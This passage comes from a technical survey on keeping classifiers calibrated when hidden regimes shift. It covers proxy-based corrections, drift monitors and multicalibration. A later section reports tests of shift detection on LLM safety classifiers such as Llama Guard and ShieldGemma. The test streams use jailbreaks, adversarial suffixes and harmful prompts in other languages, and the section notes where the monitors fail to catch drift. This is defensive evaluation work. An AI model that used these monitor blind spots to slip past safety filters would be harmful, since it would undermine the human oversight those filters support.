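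A modified version of the two-team example illustrates their argument. Suppose prompts no longer go to the teams at random, and A receives more of the short ones. The log records the time of each verdict, which is the proxy, and the type of harm the reviewer suspected, which is the concept. Within a team, the time is independent of the prompt and the verdict. For a given team and type of harm, the verdict does not depend on the prompt's length. The table gives counts for 2,000 old prompts, all with the same type of harm.

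| Prompts | All, day | All, night | Unsafe, day | Unsafe, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 780 | 320 | 717 | 208 |
| Long | 320 | 580 | 248 | 327 |

Each count includes prompts from both teams. To separate the teams, we can subtract r times each count of all prompts from the matching count of prompts judged unsafe, for some number r. If r is B's rate of unsafe verdicts, B's prompts cancel out and leave a multiple of A's count. The ratio of day to night in the remaining counts must then be the same for short and long prompts, because time and length are unrelated within a team.

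With r = 0.55, the remainders are 288 and 32 for short prompts and 72 and 8 for long ones, a ratio of 9 to 1 in both rows. With r = 0.95, the ratio is 1 to 4 in both rows. No other value of r gives both rows the same ratio. One team therefore finds 95% of prompts unsafe and does 90% of its work by day, and the other finds 55% unsafe and does 20% of its work by day. For more than two regimes, the calculation becomes an eigenvalue problem in which the eigenvalues are the regimes' rates and the eigenvectors give the distribution of the proxy in each regime.

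The remaining steps are simpler:

1. About 71% of short prompts have daytime verdicts. If a fraction a of them went to A, then 0.9a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.71, so a is about 73%. The same calculation gives 22% for long prompts.
2. It follows that 80% of A's prompts and 30% of B's are short. If short prompts fall from 55% to 40% of the traffic in the new population, A's share must have fallen from 50% to 20%. This is the same calculation as inverting a confusion matrix.
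3. Reweighting the teams by their new shares lowers the probability for short prompts from 0.84 to 0.71 and for long ones from 0.64 to 0.58, with no new labels.

The procedure doesn't identify which team is which, but the final probabilities don't depend on the names. The input and the proxy must each have at least as many values as there are regimes, and every regime in the new population must have occurred in the old one. The regimes must also differ in their rates and in their distributions of inputs. If prompts went to the teams at random, as in the original example, every value of r would make the rows agree, and the new inputs would contain no information about the new shares.

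Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 simulated cases in which one of two regimes grew from 10% to 90% of the population. The old probabilities had a root-mean-square error of 0.194, and the correction reduced it to 0.056. This test measures the quality of the probabilities fairly directly, although the team chose the simulation so that an uncorrected classifier would fail.

With continuous inputs, the main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which depends only on ranking. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The uncorrected classifier scored 0.69 and the label-shift corrections about 0.68, while weighting for covariate shift scored 0.33, worse than guessing. A neural network that modelled the hidden regimes scored 0.81, compared with 0.92 when the regimes were known. The continuous version of the eigenvalue method did worse than no correction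 when the proxy was very noisy. The assumptions about proxies and concepts can't be fully tested because the regime is unobserved.

### Correcting without recovering the regimes

*Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024) avoids estimating the regimes. One of its methods replaces the concept with labelled data from several old populations that have different mixes of regimes. Unlike the corrections described so far, this method can handle the original two teams, who receive prompts at random.

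Suppose again that A does 90% of its work by day and B does 20%. Among prompts that score 0.8, A handles 62.5% in one month, so 63.75% have daytime verdicts and 80% are unsafe. In another month, A handles 40%, so 48% have daytime verdicts and 71% are unsafe. Someone who knows nothing about the teams can still see that the share with daytime verdicts fell by 15.75 points and the unsafe share fell by 9. If the daytime share falls to 34% in a third month, a straight line through the first two months predicts that 63% are unsafe, which is the true rate when A handles 20% of the prompts.

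Tsai and colleagues express this relation as a bridge function, which assigns a number to each value of the proxy. Within every regime, the average of these numbers equals the rate of positives. Here the numbers are about 1.007 for day and 0.436 for night. The average is 0.9 × 1.007 + 0.1 × 0.436 = 0.95 for A and 0.55 for B, so it is also right for any mix of A and B.

The correction requires proxies in the new population as well, and at least as many old populations as there are regimes. If the regime varies continuously, no finite number of old populations is enough in general. The correction also fails if the proxy's relation to the regime changes, for example if the teams swap shifts. Since a bridge function can exceed 1, an estimate built from it may not be a valid probability.

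In simulations with three old populations, the method had an AUROC of 0.88 in one task, compared with 0.80 for a classifier trained on all the old data together. In another task, the scores were much closer, at 0.86 and 0.85. On real chest X-rays, with the patient's age as the proxy and only two old populations, the method did no better than similar models without the correction. The team suggests that the populations may have been too few or too alike.

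A version that used radiology reports as the concept recovered much of the lost performance on the X-rays. But this version also needs reports from the new population, and the labels came from those same reports. The unlabelled data therefore contained much of the information in the labels, so the result is weak evidence for settings where labels are missing.

### Weaker requirements

Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, present a method that requires only a proxy for the hidden regime or data from several earlier populations, and no proxy after deployment. They train one network to estimate the probability that a case belongs to each regime, and another with a separate output for each regime. When the regimes' shares of the population change, they reweight the membership probabilities and keep the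 second network's outputs unchanged.

In return, they assume that each regime has some inputs that almost certainly come from it. If every regime has an input that belongs to it with probability at least η, the error in the estimated memberships is at most a constant times (1 − η)/(2η − 1). That factor is 0.01 when η is 0.99 and 0.125 when η is 0.9, but 2 when η is 0.6, which is too large to usefully bound the error in a probability. Prompts assigned to teams at random violate the assumption completely, because no prompt is more likely to come from B than from A.

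Prashant and colleagues tested the method on five prediction tasks from US census data. In three of them, a minority regime grew from 5% to 95% of cases. Accuracy at predicting commutes over 20 minutes rose from 55.2% with ordinary training to 65.8%, and accuracy at predicting public health insurance rose from 77.6% to 80.9%. Both tasks used an artificial proxy. With real proxies for disability, accuracy at predicting employment rose from 67.0% to 70.9%. These results show that the method improves decisions under large shifts, but accuracy doesn't measure calibration, since a prediction can be on the right side of 0.5 and still be far from the true probability.

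The more recent *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* proves that a proxy need not distinguish every regime if the old populations mix the distinguishable classes of regimes in sufficiently different ways. The differences that matter for the outcome must still show up between those classes. For example, if two teams both work at night but apply different standards, we cannot tell from the time of day that one has taken over work from the other. Because expert judgements are expensive, the method also chooses which cases to send to an expert for a proxy judgement.

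*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (2025) covers a case where one combination of class and background is missing from the old data. Accurate prediction is still possible if the other combinations provide enough structure, but the method does not extend to an entirely new background. *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (2025) applies the proxy approach to causal effects instead of predictions.

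### Bounding the error in an unobserved group

When the regimes cannot be identified, a proxy may still limit how badly calibrated a classifier can be. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, consider groups, such as those based on race, that are missing from the data used to evaluate a classifier. A second model guesses membership from the features, and its error rate e is known from other data. They prove that

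calibration error in the true group ≤ calibration error in the guessed group + min(e, √(e × MSE)),

where MSE is the classifier's mean squared error. The bound holds even if the outcome depends on the group after accounting for the features.

Both calibration errors in this formula count the group's cases as a fraction of the whole population. In the earlier example, 37.5% of the prompts scoring 0.8 are Portuguese, and the rule that guesses Portuguese from "ã" or "ç" misses a tenth of those, so it is wrong for 3.75% of the prompts with that score. After calibration on the guessed group, the bound is 0.0375. Dividing by the Portuguese share, 0.375, gives an average error of at most 10 points within Portuguese. The actual error was just under 4 points. For the two teams, the best guess from the text is always A, which is wrong 37.5% of the time. The bound on the error for B is then 65 points,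 while the actual error is 25.

When predicting income from census data, Bharti and colleagues could initially guarantee a calibration error of at most 0.21 in every group. Multicalibration on the guessed groups lowered this bound to 0.13. On chest X-rays, the bound for one classifier fell from 0.42 to 0.13. But the error is weighted by group size, so a bound of 0.13 allows an average error of 26 percentage points in a group that makes up half the population, and it guarantees nothing for a group that makes up less than 13%.

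## Monitoring a deployed classifier and recalibrating when it drifts

All the corrections so far assume that something stays fixed after deployment, such as the rates within each regime or a proxy's relation to the regime. An assumption that held at launch may fail a few months later. On the monitoring view, operators should therefore not trust a correction fitted in advance for long. They should watch new cases, raise an alarm when something changes, collect labels for recent cases and refit the recalibration map.

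Monitoring requires no theory about the regimes, only a signal that changes when reliability changes. The obvious signal is the error rate on recent cases, but computing it requires true labels, which often arrive late or never. Much of the research on monitoring is therefore about how to estimate reliability from unlabelled cases.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Let q be the classifier's confidence in its prediction, and let C be 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is not. If the confidence is calibrated, its average equals the accuracy:

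E[q] = E[P(C = 1 | q)], because calibration means that P(C = 1 | q) = q;

E[P(C = 1 | q)] = E[C], because the accuracies at each level of confidence average to the overall accuracy.

*Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) derives confidence intervals for this estimate. In its simulations of covariate shift, average confidence often beat more complex estimators, but the ranking depended heavily on the case. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) shows that calibrated probabilities can also be used to estimate other measures, such as precision and recall. If a classifier flags 200 prompts that each have a 0.8 probability of being unsafe, and passes 800 that each have a 0.05 probability, it should have caught about 160 unsafe prompts and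 missed about 40, so its precision and recall are both about 80%.

The argument is circular as a way to detect drift, because the proof assumes calibration in the new population and drift destroys that calibration. Average confidence minus accuracy is the average miscalibration, so the estimate is wrong by exactly the miscalibration that the operator wants to measure. When team A's share of the prompts scoring 0.8 falls from 62.5% to 20%, the proportion that are unsafe falls to 63%, but the average confidence at that score is still 80%. This fits Moreo's proof that calibrating a classifier on unlabelled data and predicting its accuracy there are equivalent problems.

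*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) first adapts the calibration to the new inputs and then estimates performance from it. This removes the circularity but assumes covariate shift. Neural networks' confidence is also biased on minority classes, and unsafe prompts are usually a minority, so *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) adds separate parameters for each class.

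### Average thresholded confidence

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) introduces average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled cases without requiring calibrated confidence. ATC chooses a confidence threshold so that the fraction of old labelled cases below it equals the classifier's error rate on those cases. The fraction of new cases below the same threshold is the estimated new error rate. For example, if the classifier was wrong on 10% of old cases, and 10% of all old cases had confidence below 0.62, the threshold is 0.62. If 17% of new cases fall below 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 83%.

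The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points, after temperature scaling on the old data. The ATC figures use entropy, a measure of how spread out the predicted probabilities are, instead of the highest probability. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 group ImageNet's classes into broader ones, so a test can include subtypes missing from the training data.

| Data and change | Average confidence | ATC |
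|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| Amazon reviews, natural shift | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC did much better than average confidence, but its error of 11 or 18 points where new subpopulations appeared is too large for most monitoring.

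The method must fail under some shifts. Garg and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on the classifier, unlabelled data determine the accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift determine p(y given x) in the new population. The earlier two-score classifier flagged 18% of cases before the shift and 27.75% after it, and two different shifts could have produced the same unlabelled scores. Under label shift, prevalence has risen from 20% to 35% and the error rate from 10% to 13.75%. If the rate of positives at each score is unchanged instead, the error rate is about 11.5%.

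When the mix of regimes changes, ATC's estimate is exact if the fraction of cases below the threshold equals the error rate within every regime. Garg and colleagues analyse a simple model that meets this condition, in which a classifier relies partly on a misleading feature and all its low-confidence cases come from the group where that feature points to the wrong label. English and Portuguese prompts with identical scores break the condition, because the same fraction of each falls below any threshold while their error rates are 5% and 45%.

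### Tracking the error rate with labels

If some labels arrive, even after a delay, the operator can track errors directly. But repeated testing produces false alarms. An operator who tests weekly on separate data, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, solve this with a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a chosen probability, however often anyone looks. They compute an upper bound U on the old error rate from held-out labels. After t new labels, they compute a lower bound L on the average error rate since deployment, and raise an alarm when

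L > U + tolerance.

If the error rate has not risen by more than the tolerance, the method can raise an alarm only if at least one of the bounds is wrong. Allowing each bound a 2.5% chance of failure keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%. The proof assumes nothing about the type of shift, so the method also works for the two teams of reviewers. It can track any bounded loss, including the Brier score, which penalizes poor calibration as well as wrong decisions.

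Harmless shifts do not trigger the alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested it on handwritten digits with a tolerance of 10 points, blurring the images, moving them or drawing zigzags over them. Only moving them consistently harmed the classifier, though this is perhaps the least disruptive change to a human reader. When they added fog to photographs, only the thickest fog consistently did enough damage to trigger the alarm.

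The average error rate since deployment can respond slowly to a late change. Suppose U plus the tolerance is 17.5%, and the error rate jumps from 10% to 30% after 10,000 labelled cases. The average takes another 6,000 labelled cases to reach 17.5%, even before allowing for uncertainty. One remedy is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee to a bound on the average wait for a false alarm, which is at least 1,000 cases if each test has a false-alarm probability of 0.001. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that a related method has a shorter expected delay when the shift does more harm.

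Checking calibration itself, bin by bin, takes more labels. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) reduces the number needed by correcting the estimate of squared calibration error for sampling noise. With this correction, going from 10 bins to 1,000 multiplies the required number of labels by about 10, instead of about 100.

### Tracking estimated errors without labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace the missing labels with a second model that predicts the first model's errors (*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*). They use it only to flag cases where a large error is likely, because its predictions may be poor. On labelled data from before deployment, they choose the cutoffs to catch as many large errors as possible while keeping at most about 20% of flags false. After deployment, they track the fraction of cases that are flagged, subtract the pre-deployment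 rate of false flags, and raise an alarm when the remainder has clearly risen.

The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that false flags do not become more common after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in realistic settings. Even if it holds, the method may miss a harmful shift. For example, if team B takes over from team A, the second model flags the same fraction of prompts as before.

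In tests on four tabular datasets, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Simply averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, with 41% of alarms false, though the comparison is approximate because the two methods use different definitions of harm. Another test used US census data, with classifiers trained on one state's data from 2014 and applied to other states and later years. There the method detected only 48% of harmful shifts, but just 2% of its alarms were false, so an alarm from such a monitor is more informative than the absence of one.

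### Watching the scores

A simpler monitor compares the distribution of recent scores with an older one. The usual test is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. The operator stores a reference sample of scores, keeps a sliding window of the latest 100 or so, and computes

D = the largest value of |F_window(s) − F_reference(s)| over all scores s,

where F(s) is the fraction of scores at or below s. If 95% of reference scores but only 65% of recent ones are at or below 0.5, D is at least 0.30.

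The windows overlap, so the threshold in a standard KS table would give too many false alarms. One can instead run the monitor on many streams without a shift, record the largest D in each, and set the threshold near the top of those values. A larger reference sample permits a lower threshold. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports an experiment in which increasing the reference sample from 100 scores to 500 lowered the threshold from 0.292 to 0.187. When shifted prompts made up 30% of the traffic, the monitor detected the shift in all ten streams with the larger sample, compared with four with the smaller one.

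A window forgets old evidence, so it can miss a small change that persists. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test adds the evidence up. For scores that normally average 0.05, one version updates a running total by

total = max(0, previous total + score − 0.10).

Ordinary scores bring the total back to zero. If the average score rises to 0.15, the total grows by about 0.05 per case and crosses a threshold of 1 after about 20 cases. Sandoval and Topcu use tests like this on estimated errors to decide when to buy labels and refit.

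In a simulation by Leong, a CUSUM test detected shifted prompts after about 930 cases when they made up 4% of traffic. The KS test needed them to make up 20% of traffic to detect the change reliably. But the simulation drew scores from an artificial distribution and started each test exactly when the shift began, which favours CUSUM.

### Shift detection on four safety classifiers

Leong's main study applied the KS monitor to two small classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation (86 million parameters each), and two larger ones, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) and ShieldGemma (9 billion). Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted prompts of one type: paraphrased harmful requests, mixed-language prompts, harmful requests inside long texts, published jailbreaks, or harmful requests with machine-optimised suffixes. The four classifiers, five types of shift, 20 random seeds and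 two window sizes gave 800 streams.

In 86.8% of cases, the monitor raised its first alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. In the other 13.2%, it raised a false alarm, either before the shift or on the matching stream. It never missed a shift entirely. With a window of 100, the average detection delay was about 40 prompts, but this varied by classifier and shift, from 24 prompts for DeBERTa on jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard on mixed-language prompts.

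These figures are weak evidence that the monitor can detect a loss of reliability. The test switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so even a classifier that recognised every harmful prompt would have triggered the alarm. In two thirds of the long texts, the test software had cut off the harmful passage, so the monitor was responding to the harmless text around it. Leong states that the study measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not of falling accuracy.

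Leong combined 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including general chat, code and creative writing, and scored them with DeBERTa. On this mixed traffic, the KS test's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% because the test responds to any change in the mix of sources. Resetting the threshold on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. For CUSUM, one run produced false alarms in every stream and another showed almost no increase, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

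Before this test, Leong removed harmless prompts that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing prompts. On unfiltered traffic, a rise in creative writing would be a harmful shift because DeBERTa would wrongly flag most of the new prompts. An operator could not tell from a KS alarm whether the extra high scores came from creative writing or from attacks.

### Conformal prediction after an alarm

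After an alarm, the operator needs some way to act before new labels arrive. One option is conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels for each case instead of a probability. For a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. For each labelled calibration case, compute 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label.
2. Find the cutoff that 90% of these values do not exceed, with a small adjustment for the sample size.
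3. For a new case, keep every label for which 1 minus its probability is at or below the cutoff.
4. If exactly one label remains, use it. Otherwise abstain, for example by sending the case to a person.

If new cases come from the same population as the calibration cases, the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time. The proportion of sets that contain the true label is called the coverage. Weighted conformal prediction extends the guarantee to covariate shift by applying importance weights to the calibration cases and the new case in the second step.

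Suppose 10% of calibration prompts are Portuguese and the rest are English. A cutoff of 0.40 covers 95% of the English prompts and 45% of the Portuguese ones, or 90% overall. If Portuguese grows to half the traffic, coverage falls to 70%. Weighting each Portuguese calibration prompt by 5 and each English one by 0.56 raises the cutoff, say to 0.70, where it covers 81% of Portuguese prompts and 99% of English ones. Overall coverage is again 90%, but as with a pooled map, it is too low for Portuguese and too high for English. The higher cutoff also means that a prompt with a 0.40 chance of being unsafe now keeps both labels and goes to a person.

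Leong estimated the weights with a logistic regression that distinguishes old prompts from new ones by their embeddings, and limited each weight to between 0.1 and 10. The table shows the results for paraphrased harmful prompts. With 300 calibration prompts, the effective sample size reaches 300 when all the weights are equal.

| Classifier | Coverage before shift | After shift, unweighted | After shift, weighted | Effective sample size |
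|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% | 46 |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% | 300 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% | 300 |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% | 300 |

For three of the four classifiers, reweighting had almost no effect. The embeddings have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, but the regression was fitted to only 300 old prompts and 200 new ones. With more dimensions than examples, a linear model can usually separate two groups perfectly even if they differ only by chance. It then gives every old prompt almost no chance of being new, so every old prompt's weight falls to the minimum of 0.1. Weighting the old prompts equally is the same as not weighting them, apart from a small effect from the weight of 1 that Leong gave each new case.

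The failure is easy to miss because the method still returns a cutoff, and an effective sample size of 300 out of 300 is normally a good sign. To test the explanation, Leong randomly split unshifted prompts into "old" and "new" groups and trained the regression to tell them apart using Text-Moderation's embeddings. It was 94% accurate on the prompts it was trained on but no better than chance on others. DeBERTa's embeddings have the same number of dimensions and did not collapse in this check, so the number of dimensions alone does not explain the failure.

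Principal component analysis, which compresses embeddings into the few directions where they vary most, partly repaired the method. With 32 dimensions, coverage on published jailbreaks rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The weights collapsed again at 64 dimensions for ShieldGemma and at 128 for both classifiers. Leong did not test whether principal component analysis restores coverage on the other shifts.

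The recovered coverage may also be less useful than it appears. All the calibration prompts were safe and all the shifted ones counted as unsafe, so the classes changed along with the inputs. No weighting of safe prompts can show how a classifier errs on unsafe ones. A high enough cutoff gives 100% coverage by keeping both labels for every prompt, but the classifier then makes no useful decisions. Leong did not measure how often the classifiers abstained.

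### Score changes and reliability changes

Amoukou and colleagues generated 7,273 shifts by removing some kinds of cases from the training data and then reintroducing them. Even with access to the true errors, a test for a rise in average error detected one in only 1,218 shifts (17%). Some of the other shifts may have caused increases too small to detect, but an operator who refitted after every shift would mostly be collecting labels for little benefit.

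The opposite failure, in which calibration worsens but the scores don't shift, is more dangerous. If English and Portuguese prompts have the same distribution of scores, replacing English with Portuguese leaves that distribution unchanged, even as the unsafe rate among prompts scored 0.8 falls from 95% towards 55%. A test on embeddings could detect the new language, but it would also respond to harmless changes of topic. Leong tried one such test, and it detected the shift in all 120 streams as soon as a full window of shifted prompts was available.

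| Change | Test on scores | Test on embeddings | Test on labelled errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New topics change the scores, but accuracy is the same | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Portuguese replaces English, with the same scores | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Team B takes over from team A | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |

Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that their monitor can miss changes that don't affect its estimated errors. Leong cites a finding that small changes in embeddings can ruin a safety classifier's accuracy while its confidence stays high.

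Regularly labelling a random sample of cases is therefore hard to replace. With 100 labels for prompts scoring 0.8, the standard error is 4 percentage points, small enough to reveal a fall from 80% to 63%, whatever caused it. Tests that use no labels can respond within dozens of cases, which can help an operator decide when to buy extra labels, but the random checks are still needed when these tests detect nothing.

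Refitting can lag behind when the mix keeps changing. If team A handles most prompts on weekdays and team B at weekends, a map fitted to weekend labels outputs 0.63 at a score where the weekday rate is 0.80. It may be the weekend again before new labels correct the map. A single map fitted to the whole week would be wrong on both weekdays and weekends. An operator who notices the pattern could fit separate maps for weekdays and weekends, which would work until the teams changed their schedule.

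## Does calibration within groups survive a change of population?

If a classifier stayed calibrated through every change in the mix of groups, its operator would never have to wait for new labels. Multicalibration might make this possible, because a new population often consists of the old groups in different proportions. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem to this effect, which fully covers some hidden regimes but does not apply to others.

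### The reweighting argument

Let p(x) and q(x) be the densities of the inputs in the old and new populations, and let w(x) = q(x)/p(x). Under covariate shift, each input has the same chance of a positive outcome in both populations, so

average of Y − f(x) in the new population = average of w(x) × (Y − f(x)) in the old one.

The right-hand side needs labels only from the old population. It also looks like a calibration condition on a group, which is a weight of 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. Kim and colleagues therefore let the collection of groups include weights of any size. Suppose the weighted error in the old population is at most α for every weight in the collection. The classifier's average error is then at most α in any new population whose density ratio is in the collection. If the ratio is only close to some weight c, the average error is at most

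α + average of |w(x) − c(x)| in the old population,

because the error on a single case never exceeds 1.

Importance weighting uses the same ratio but must re-estimate it for every new population. Kim and colleagues call a classifier universally adaptable if its average error in every new population is at most slightly larger than that of importance weighting fitted to that population.

A small average error is weaker than calibration. A classifier whose probabilities are 10 points too high at 0.9 and 10 points too low at 0.3 can have an average error of zero. The main theorem needs only multiaccuracy, which is weaker than multicalibration because it requires the right average in each weighted group but not at each score. For calibration to hold after the shift, the collection must also contain each weight restricted to each bin of scores. More generally, Ye and Li (2026) prove in *Multicalibration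 Boosting* that a classifier multicalibrated on the products of the possible density ratios and some further groups stays multicalibrated on those groups after the shift. The tolerance grows in proportion to the distance between the true ratio and the nearest one in the collection.

### When only the regime shares change

Latent shift gives the density ratio a simple form. Let p(u) and q(u) be the old and new shares of regime u. Because the inputs within each regime keep their distribution,

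q(x) = Σ q(u) p(x | u), and by Bayes' rule p(x | u) = p(u | x) p(x) / p(u).

Substituting the second equation into the first and dividing by p(x) gives

w(x) = Σ [q(u) / p(u)] × p(u | x), summing over the regimes u.

The ratio is the sum of the membership probabilities, each weighted by the factor by which that group's share changes. Suppose English falls from 50% to 13% of prompts and Portuguese rises from 50% to 87%, so their shares change by factors of 0.26 and 1.74. For the prompt "chocolate", which had a 60% chance of being English, the ratio is 0.6 × 0.26 + 0.4 × 1.74, or about 0.85. Direct counting gives the same ratio, since the prompt's overall frequency falls from 2.5 to 2.13 per 10,000 prompts.

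The regimes' new shares enter the calculation only as constants. Suppose the outcome does not depend on the regime once the input is known, and a classifier's errors average to zero at each score when weighted by the probability of membership in each regime. The classifier is then calibrated for any new mix of regimes, even if the mix is unknown. This is why the likelihood calibration error of Dai and colleagues, which assigns errors to regimes in proportion to membership probability, is robust to changes in the shares.

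The groups do not have to match the regimes exactly. In the earlier example, a group for prompts containing "ã" or "ç" included 90% of the Portuguese prompts. Among prompts that had scored 0.8, multicalibration gave 0.55 to that group and 0.93 to the rest. After English falls to 13%, the prompts in the group are still unsafe 55% of the time, but the rate among the rest is 84%, because more of them are now Portuguese. Across all prompts that had scored 0.8, the average error is under 3 points, compared with 17 for the pooled map.

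Small errors can grow after the shift, however. If the membership-weighted error of each regime is at most α, the average error after the shift is at most α times the sum of the ratios q(u)/p(u). For the two languages, that sum is 2. If a regime grows from 5% of cases to 95%, the sum is about 19, so an error of one percentage point could become 19 points. Ye and Li's bound also grows this way, because it divides the tolerance by the old share of the group that takes over. A rare regime that is expected to become common therefore needs much tighter calibration, but rare regimes have the fewest labels.

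The argument also requires the mix of cases within each regime to stay the same. Suppose half of the English prompts scoring 0.8 are about chemistry, of which 90% are unsafe, and half are about history, of which 70% are unsafe. The score is right on average for these prompts, however many arrive. But if chemistry grows to three quarters of them, 85% are unsafe. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a similar limit for the coverage of prediction sets. Choosing a separate cutoff for each group removes the error from pooling different groups, but any shift within a group still counts in full. Separate cutoffs are also less precise, because each is based on fewer calibration cases. If a group has 50 of 1,000 cases, the sampling term in the bound rises from 0.1 to 2 percentage points.

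### Tests on surveys and simulations

Kim and colleagues tested universal adaptability on two American health surveys linked to death records. They trained a random forest on 20,050 adults from one survey to predict death within 15 years, then corrected it for multiaccuracy. In the second survey, 76% of respondents were white, compared with 43% in the first, and 17.6% died, compared with 27.7%. The table gives the error in the estimated death rate for the second survey, in percentage points.

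| People in the second survey | First survey's death rate | Importance weighting | Random forest | Corrected random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10.1 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Women | 8.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Aged 75 and over | 4.2 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Hispanic | 8.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

The correction reduced the forest's error in all 12 demographic groups except people aged 75 and over. In 7 of the 12, the corrected forest also came closer to the actual death rate than importance weighting fitted separately to each group. This is good evidence that one model can serve many populations. But the errors could still be large relative to the death rate. Among people aged 18 to 24, 2.2% died, and the corrected estimate was almost twice that. The test compared only average death rates, so it does not show that calibration survived at each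 level of risk.

The collection has to suit the shift. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues predicted voting from online interviews and exaggerated the difference between those interviews and higher-quality surveys. When a logistic formula generated the shift, correcting the forest with ridge regression, a form of linear regression, kept the error low, while decision trees left a considerable error. The trees did well when a decision tree generated the shift. In Ye and Li's simulations, which used nonlinear subgroups and shifts, linear and constant corrections helped little, and trees helped much more. Ye and Li suggest trees as the safer default when little is known about the shift, but the voting experiment is a reason for caution.

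The benefit of correction also depends on the amount of training data. Kern, Kim and Zhou (2024), in *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts*, applied multiaccuracy to estimates of how much a treatment helps different patients. In their simulations, the correction helped most when the shift was strong and the training set small. For one of their two estimators, the gain shrank as the training data grew. With unlimited data, a flexible enough model learns the true p(y | x), which needs no correction under any covariate shift.

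Ye and Li also simulated groups defined by two yes-or-no variables, standing for gender and ethnicity, that affected the outcome but were not available to the original model or the correction. Every type of correction, including trees, improved the groups' average errors only negligibly. Correction would therefore have had almost no benefit in a population consisting of only one of those groups.

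### When the outcome depends on the regime

The same problem arises with the two teams of reviewers. When team A's share falls from 62.5% to 20%, the prompts stay the same, so every weight w(x) is still 1, as with importance weighting. The reweighting argument therefore implies that a score of 0.8 is still calibrated, but the true rate is 0.63.

To represent the new population, the weights have to depend on the verdict. Unsafe verdicts at that score fall from 80% to 63% and safe ones rise from 20% to 37%, so the correct weights are

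0.63 / 0.80 = 0.79 for an unsafe verdict, and 0.37 / 0.20 = 1.85 for a safe one.

Two identical prompts with different verdicts need different weights. Groups defined on the text cannot provide them, however many groups there are, because identical prompts always fall in the same groups. Kim and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays fixed.

Kern and colleagues try to extend the guarantee to hidden variables by averaging the required weights over them, which leaves a function of the input. They acknowledge that the data cannot reveal whether the collection contains the right function. There is a more basic problem in the example of the teams. At a score of 0.8, the correct weights average 0.80 × 0.79 + 0.20 × 1.85, or 1, so the averaged weights make no correction. Averaging is harmless only if the outcome does not depend on the hidden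 variable once the input is known.

### Groups defined on inputs and outcomes together

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, respond by letting the weights depend on the outcome as well. Their condition is that, among the cases with any score v,

average of h(x, y) × (y − v) = 0, for every weight h in the collection.

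If h is the ratio of the new joint density of inputs and outcomes to the old one, this is calibration in the new population. The extension therefore covers every kind of shift, if the collection contains the right ratio and every kind of case in the new population also occurs in the old one.

Wu and colleagues prove that the condition is equivalent to invariance. A classifier is invariant across several populations if the rate of positives at each score is the same in all of them. A single recalibration map can then calibrate it in every population, and no further map can improve it in any of them.

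A classifier that is calibrated within every group may be inaccurate or may not exist. If team A is stricter than team B on every prompt, A labels a larger share of any set of prompts unsafe. No single probability can then be right for both teams, so no classifier that uses only the text can be calibrated for both.

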